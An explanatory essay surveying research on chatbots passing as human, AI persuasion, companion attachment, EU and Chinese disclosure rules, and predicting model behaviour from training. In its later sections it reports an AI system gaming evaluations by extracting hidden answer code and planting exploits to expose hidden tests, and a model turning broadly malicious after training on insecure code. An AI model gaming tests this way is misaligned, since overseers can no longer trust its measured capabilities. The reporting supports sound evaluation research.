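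When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, judges picked it as the human over the real person in 185 of 254 games. The character was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, left out full stops, usually wrote fewer than five words and didn't know much. This suited the judges' approach. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A partner's ignorance was also one of the more reliable signs of a human, so the character worked partly by hiding what the model could do.

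Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. They were comparing their partners with an idea of how AI behaves, which gives an advantage to a machine that doesn't fit that idea. Judges who knew a lot about language models did no better than the others.

The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, a warning that people who get an unexpected message don't have. But they had only five minutes, were talking to strangers, and had nothing to lose by answering wrong. The few who said something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore its instructions, were right most often. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can pass as human in a short chat between strangers. It did not test whether a chatbot can impersonate a relative, such as a grandson, which also requires knowing the family.

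### Changing people's minds

Dennett also feared that whoever controlled the fakes would be able to talk people into things. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the other party was a person or a machine.

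Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, a conversation with AI moved people about 13 points towards the policy, while conversations with ordinary participants moved them 4.7 points, professional fundraisers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

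The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. A typical AI reply was 294 words long and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

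The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. A persuader like this doesn't need to know which of its claims are true, so it could do a lot of harm without comprehension.

The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026 the researchers questioned many of the same people again, five to ten months after the conversations. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders was too small to detect. When people had a new chance to give to the charity, the researchers found no lasting effect of either. This counts against the idea that one clever conversation can capture somebody's mind. It is weaker evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day, because the study did not assign anyone repeated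 conversations on the same subject.

### Growing attached

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment on attachment. The researchers altered a chatbot's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, much as others had edited the board inside the Othello network. Users became more attached, on every measure, to the versions that sought a relationship. Attachment was highest at moderate settings and lower at stronger ones.

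Users' distress at the thought of separation rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, or nearly 8 points in four weeks, and it rose faster with versions that sought a relationship more strongly. Attachment grew even though the quality of the relationship declined over the month. This looks more like the hold on people's attention that Dennett described than a friendship going well.

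Other results are less alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which attachment was associated with greater wellbeing but also a less clear sense of self. A survey can't show which came first, since unhappy or lonely people may use these apps differently.

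How companies design the apps also matters. The paper that cites the word-game trial also describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye, which kept people talking for longer. Users may find it hard to leave even though they know the app is not a person.

### What nobody in these studies measured

These experiments cover three of Dennett's fears: that machines would pass as people, persuade them and hold their attention. None tested whether machines can exploit what his essay calls people's "most irresistible fears and anxieties" (quoted in Wadler, 2023, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*). The persuasion team told its models to supply information, so the models' success shows that a machine can persuade without frightening people.

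The experiments also don't measure the loss of trust between real people, the harm that gave counterfeit people their name. To measure it, researchers could ask pairs of strangers to play a game in which each decides how much money to entrust to the other, and warn half the pairs that some players are bots. If the warned players entrusted less to partners who were in fact human, the possibility of fakes alone would have reduced trust. An experiment can't test in advance the larger claim that democracy or civilisation could fail.

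### What the law now requires

Wadler asked in 2023 whether anyone was campaigning for a law like the one Dennett wanted. No law described here goes that far, but the European Union and China have adopted parts of his plan.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make or use AI systems to make it clear when people are dealing with AI, according to a September 2026 summary by the law firm Houthoff. A company that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is a deepfake, and Lumenova AI (2026) notes that the company can't pass this duty to the model's supplier. Most of the article's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU had amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment left the substance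 of the transparency duties unchanged.

Article 50 also requires AI-generated content to be marked. The provisional deal of May 2026 set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for this, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). A voluntary code of practice covers how to mark the content, and the European Commission may set common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

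- Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them how long they have been using it after every two hours of continuous use.
- They may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anybody under 18.
- They may not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.
- They must let users leave promptly, without drawing out the conversation.
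- If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, they must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The rule about leaving addresses the tactics that the audit found in five of the six companion apps. A notice that the companion is artificial would do nothing to prevent those tactics. Separate Chinese measures, set out in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网信办发布 AI 生成合成内容标识办法*, require AI-generated files to carry both visible or audible labels and hidden marks in their data.

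Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots with a draft of the Chinese rules. On Xin's reading, the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, so the law intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach assumes users are vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself.

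| Dennett's remedy | EU, Article 50 | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the making of counterfeit people | No ban | No general ban, but no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| Ban passing them off as real | Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and companies must disclose deepfakes | Providers must tell users, and app stores must check that services have completed safety assessments |
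| Put marks in AI output | Yes, with a voluntary code on how to do it | Yes, both visible and hidden |
| Make phones, computers and televisions warn users about marked output | No such duty | No such duty in the rules on human-like services |
| Strict liability and severe punishment | No strict liability in the article | Warnings, suspension of the service and modest fines |

The gap is widest in the last row. Dennett wanted executives and their technicians to risk spending "the rest of their life in prison", on top of billions in restitution, according to a passage quoted in Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People*. Under the Chinese rules, when no other law sets a penalty, the largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if a violation has harmed somebody's life or health. That is about three cents per user for a service with a million users. An order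 to shut the service down would cost a company far more.

Both sets of rules therefore allow human-like machines and regulate how companies present them. A truthful label would protect the grandmother from the fake grandson, but it does much less to limit persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that a message came from AI did not make it less persuasive.

### Why not go further?

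A ban on making human-like systems would stop much that Dennett had no reason to oppose. It would have ruled out DigiDan, which he helped make, and the Turing test that produced the best evidence for his warning. China's government encourages some human-like services, including companionship for the elderly and support for people with special needs, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

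Bans also threaten free expression. A novelist might publish a character that readers can talk to, or a satirist might build a talking politician, and somebody would have to decide whether each was too human. The Chinese rules show how such a power can spread, since the list that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that "violates socialist core values". A narrower law could avoid this, but it would have to define the harm more precisely than the term "counterfeit people" does.

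The pattern on a banknote works because the equipment a forger needs can detect it, but marks on AI text are easy to remove. A hidden mark in a file's data is lost when somebody copies the words into a new message, and a visible label can simply be deleted. A fraudster can also have a second program reword the text. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, and if most AI output were marked, an unmarked fake might look more convincing than it does now.

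Enforcement is also a problem. Latham & Watkins think China's rules are unlikely to reach providers abroad. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, which judges took for the human in 56% of games after it received a page of instructions. A thief who runs it on rented computers is already breaking the law against fraud and will ignore a disclosure law too. Dennett's strict liability for developers might keep such models off the internet, but it would also take them away from researchers, who need models whose internal workings they can study.

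Large companies are easier for the law to reach, and they run the services most people use, so the next question is what else to require of them. The persuasion study suggests one possible requirement. Limiting the AI to about 50 words every minute and a half removed its lead over the best human persuaders, which a label probably would not have done. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the limit would annoy anyone who wanted a long answer. But it could be restricted to cases where a company uses AI to campaign or raise money, and a regulator could check it by timing the AI's messages.

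## What does a model's training history let us predict about its behaviour?

People who give an AI work have to guess what it can do, and most guess as they would about another person. They would assume that a mathematician who can prove theorems can also count. That is a good guess about a person, because people learn to count years before they learn to prove anything, and the later skill depends on the earlier one. A language model may have acquired the two skills in some other way, in which case the guess can fail.

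### What one good answer leads people to expect

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed online participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, from law and literature to tests of reasoning.

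For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. Whether they would change it was fairly predictable. Researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether people would connect them. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that, given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT would rank them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT's forecasts also suggest that people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

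Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with how eight real models performed. Some mismatches were striking. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of which footballer ended up in which position, but failed on an almost identical problem. It correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but couldn't identify which of two acts was clearly wrong. In each case, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

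The team scored the fit from 0 to 1. When wrong answers and missed opportunities were weighted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, at 0.57. When users would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 fitted worst, at 0.379. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence. The ranking at the 99% threshold is uncertain, since the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

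More importantly, all eight scores are low. At the strict setting, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to how likely, on average, people thought the model was to fail the questions it went on to get wrong. A score of 0.38 means that, on average, they had given it a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

A model can therefore be more capable and still cause more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model do advanced calculus may trust it with all three. If she gives it equal amounts of each, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas the first model, which she trusts only with arithmetic, makes no mistakes. The second model still gives her twice as many correct answers, so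 which one is more useful to her depends on how much harm a mistake does.

Other experiments found the same habit. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, call it "performance anthropomorphism", because people apply a model of human ability to AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants also projected their preferences, assuming that an AI would choose as they would about as strongly as they assumed it of other people.

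### The same evidence, two forecasts

Suppose that 60 of 100 people will correctly multiply two five-digit numbers by hand, and so will 60 of 100 language models working without a calculator. A user wants to know whether the person or model she is dealing with will get the answer right. She then learns that this person or model has just solved a hard calculus problem.

| | Gets the multiplication right | Gets it wrong | Total |
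|---|---|---|---|
| People who solve the calculus problem | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| People who don't | 41 | 39 | 80 |
| Models that solve the calculus problem | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Models that don't | 47 | 33 | 80 |

When a forecaster learns that a person has solved the calculus problem, her forecast that the person will also multiply correctly should rise from 60% to 95%, because 19 of the 20 people who solve the problem also multiply correctly. For a model, her forecast should rise only to 65%, or 13 out of 20. Learning about the calculus result raises the odds of success by a factor of about 12.7 for a person and 1.2 for a model. If she uses the figures for people to judge the model, she will expect it to fail once in 20 times, but it will fail seven times.

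A user can also underestimate a model by judging it as she would a person. Only one in 40 of the people who get the multiplication wrong can solve the calculus problem, so a mistake on the easy task is strong evidence that a person can't do the hard one. Among models that get the multiplication wrong, seven in 40 can solve the calculus problem, almost the same as the eight in 40 for models in general. Someone who gives up on a model after one silly mistake may never find out what it does well.

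Nobody knows the true table for models, and it changes with each generation. She would do better to test the model on thirty multiplications of the same length, which gives direct evidence and takes a few minutes.

### What the inversion thesis predicts

If language models do learn culture first and consequences later, we should expect four things:

1. Success at advanced tasks should say little about simple ones, because a model learns both from the same text and need not build one on the other.
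2. Errors should gather where people seldom write down what they know.
3. A model should behave like the people and characters in its text, because predicting them was its first training.
4. Later training on rewards should add habits that the text would not lead anyone to expect.

These predictions only partly test whether the order of learning matters, because a system that learned from text and rewards at the same time would probably show some of the same effects. The order matters most for the third prediction, because a little extra training can bring out a character only if the model can already produce it.

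### Hard tasks and easy ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared the performance of several model families with human judgements of difficulty. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models, which counts against a strong version of the prediction. But even larger models with more training in following instructions had no level of difficulty below which a user could stop checking their answers. Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, so they don't show how common such failures are.

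*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a much wider gap. Its 85 visual problems include counting the connected shapes in a picture and counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine problems (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and coding, solved three.

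Fable 5's coding ability was almost useless for predicting whether it could count loops. The models' successes also overlapped only weakly, so one model's result was a poor predictor of another's. Tests like this show that such gaps exist, but they don't measure how often users encounter them. Newer models may already do better, as they did on the ARC games.

These results support a narrower prediction. Within one kind of task, harder questions are usually harder for a model too, so success on them is some evidence, though no guarantee, that the model will succeed on easier ones. Success on one kind of task is very little evidence of success on another.

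*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the type of failure matters as well as the frequency. A competent adult who knows her weaknesses can make up for them, as a student who gets a D at midterm may work harder for the final. Her colleagues can also plan around a weakness they can foresee. A model that fails in unexpected places is harder to work with, even if it fails less often.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

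*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* cites research that linked a model's accuracy on a question to the number of documents containing the answer. This fits the second prediction, but facts that few people write about are often known to few people, so the same questions might be hard for any learner. The cipher experiments are a better test because the shifts were equally simple, yet GPT-4 could decode a common one but not a rare one.

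The same paper tested whether models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and found that they tended to answer "yes" too often. One explanation it offers is that grammatical English is far more common than ungrammatical English in training text, so the models would have been trained on few examples of what they were supposed to reject. The paper calls this speculation, because it was written without information about what the models were trained on.

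*Cognitive Dark Matter* lists wider gaps in current models, including common sense, updating what they know, and understanding other people's minds and feelings. The gap in common sense fits the prediction, since writers rarely spell out what every reader already knows, but the gap in understanding feelings fits it badly, because novels and letters often describe feelings. The paper presumes, but doesn't claim to have proved, that these gaps cause models' uneven performance.

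A written exam can only partly test this prediction, because if an examiner can word a question and mark its answer, the question is about something people can write down. Researchers would need a robot to test the skills least likely to appear in text, such as gripping a wet glass.

### Characters from the text

During pretraining, a model has to predict what many different writers and characters would say next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a chatbot is one of these characters. On this account, later training selects a helpful character, which the essay calls the Assistant, from those the model can already produce, and then refines it. To predict the effect of a training example, you ask what sort of person would give the answer it contains, and expect the Assistant to become more like that person.

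In 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. Afterwards it also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained only code. This surprising result is known as emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so training that favours the code also favours a malicious character. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then claimed that the United States had 38 states. The country did have 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when somebody might have used those names.

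When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but with requests that openly asked for it, the model didn't become broadly malicious. This is evidence against the simpler theory that bad examples make a model worse in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in the school play. The behaviour looks similar, but we would infer different things about the child.

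Researchers have also found signs of such characters inside a model. In GPT-4o, they identified a feature that was more active after emergent misalignment and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. As with the Othello board, the intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone.

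The character account is much worse at predicting mistakes. Some models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few knowledgeable people would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its written reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare the underlying model to an author. If an author believes that water boils at 50°C, her characters will say so too, even if they are meant to be chemists.

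That defence is reasonable, but it limits what the account can predict. If human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour only shows the limits of the author, we need some other way to find those limits. The account is therefore more useful for predicting what a chatbot will be inclined to do than whether it will succeed. Much of the evidence also consists of results that the account explained afterwards. The account comes closer to a forecast when it implies that adding stories of AI behaving badly to the pretraining text should make the finished chatbot behave worse, and that adding good examples should make it behave better. A 2026 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite found both effects.

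Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model they study. They say they are unsure how complete their account is. They think much more reinforcement learning might weaken it, because rewards could teach behaviour that no character in the text would show. They had not noticed this during 2025, though such training grew a great deal that year.

### Habits learned from reward

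In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the "50% time horizon". A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The estimate depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

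| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

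Reinforcement learning is an obvious explanation for this cheating, because a trick that makes the tests pass earns the same reward as a repair. The model would then be following a cue, the score, instead of the goal. METR's result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model could also have learned to cheat from human writing, which describes plenty of cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

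A developer could separate the two explanations by training two copies of one pretrained model, one on tests it can pass by cheating and the other on tests it can't. If only the first copy then cheated at new tasks, the rewards would be responsible. If both did, the habit would probably have come from the pretraining text or from the way the developer worded the tasks.

OpenAI had the legal right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

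### Predicting by desires, by training and by profile

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests. Taking the intentional stance, we might say that the agent wants to fix the program, or that it wants the tests to pass. Both desires usually predict the same behaviour, because fixing the program is usually the only way to pass. The predictions differ only when the agent can pass the tests without fixing the program. We can't tell in advance from the intentional stance which desire to attribute, but the design stance can help, because we know that developers often reward models for passing tests during training.

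The design stance can miss some effects of training. Someone who knew only that a model had been trained on insecure code would have predicted more insecure code, but not a wish to take over the world. Thinking about what kind of person writes such code helped to predict that wish. The design and intentional stances therefore work best together, with the training history suggesting which desires and character to attribute to the model.

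Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute them to the underlying model. One of their experiments makes this distinction less clear. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user asked it to solve a dice problem if a coin landed heads, and to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each result about half the probability.

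Somebody who assumed Claude preferred the dice would have guessed the direction of this effect, even though the words were the user's and not the Assistant's. But the same person would not have expected an answer that contradicted its own reasoning about 3 + 5. These examples show that the intentional stance sometimes works, but not how often, which matters a great deal on Dennett's view of belief.

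Statistical profiles do come with a measure of their accuracy. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built them for 15 language models in four steps:

1. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, for what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A separate measure records how easy it is to guess the answer.
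2. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the team checked its ratings against people's.
3. They ran each of the 15 models on the questions and found, for each scale, the level at which it succeeded half the time. These levels make up its ability profile.
4. They trained a simple program to forecast, from the ratings of a new question, whether a particular model would answer it correctly.

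A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for mathematics. On four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that. Predicting from the profile therefore avoids the assumption that misled the user in the calculus example, that somebody who is good at a hard task will be good at the rest.

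| What the forecast covered | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole new benchmarks | 0.75 |
| Any question, using only the model's average score | 0.5 |

An average score can't do better than 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success. If a model gets 79.8% on a mathematics competition, we can't tell from the score which fifth of the questions it will miss. The forecasts were also well calibrated, with stated chances of success that differed from the actual rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

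Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. The preprint's AUC on familiar tasks was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. If the 88% comes from those AUCs, it isn't the share of forecasts that were correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so forecasting success every time would have been right 71% of the time.

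A model's size and training would have been enough to guess the rough shape of its profile. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Training that favours written reasoning raised the scores for logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. Small models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model therefore scored fairly well on reasoning but poorly on knowledge.

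The forecasts' AUC fell on new benchmarks, by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. That shortage matters more now, because the strongest models of 2026 all reason in writing and are far better than the ones in the study.

A profile also describes a model on its own. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that companies usually give an agent memory and tools, which can make up for a weakness. For example, if a separate program keeps track of objects that are out of sight, the model doesn't need to. Outcomes also depend on more than ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds measures of what a model tends to do, such as how readily it seeks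 risk or gives opinions beyond its knowledge.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own ability at a task were comparatively unreliable. Their individual answers were more helpful. When models estimated the chance of some outcome, they were more accurate on the cases where they gave more extreme numbers, even if the numbers themselves were badly off. A company could therefore let a model handle the cases with extreme estimates and pass the rest to its staff. It would first have to check that this works on its own cases, because the same study found that success at predicting one thing about people often didn't carry over to predicting another.
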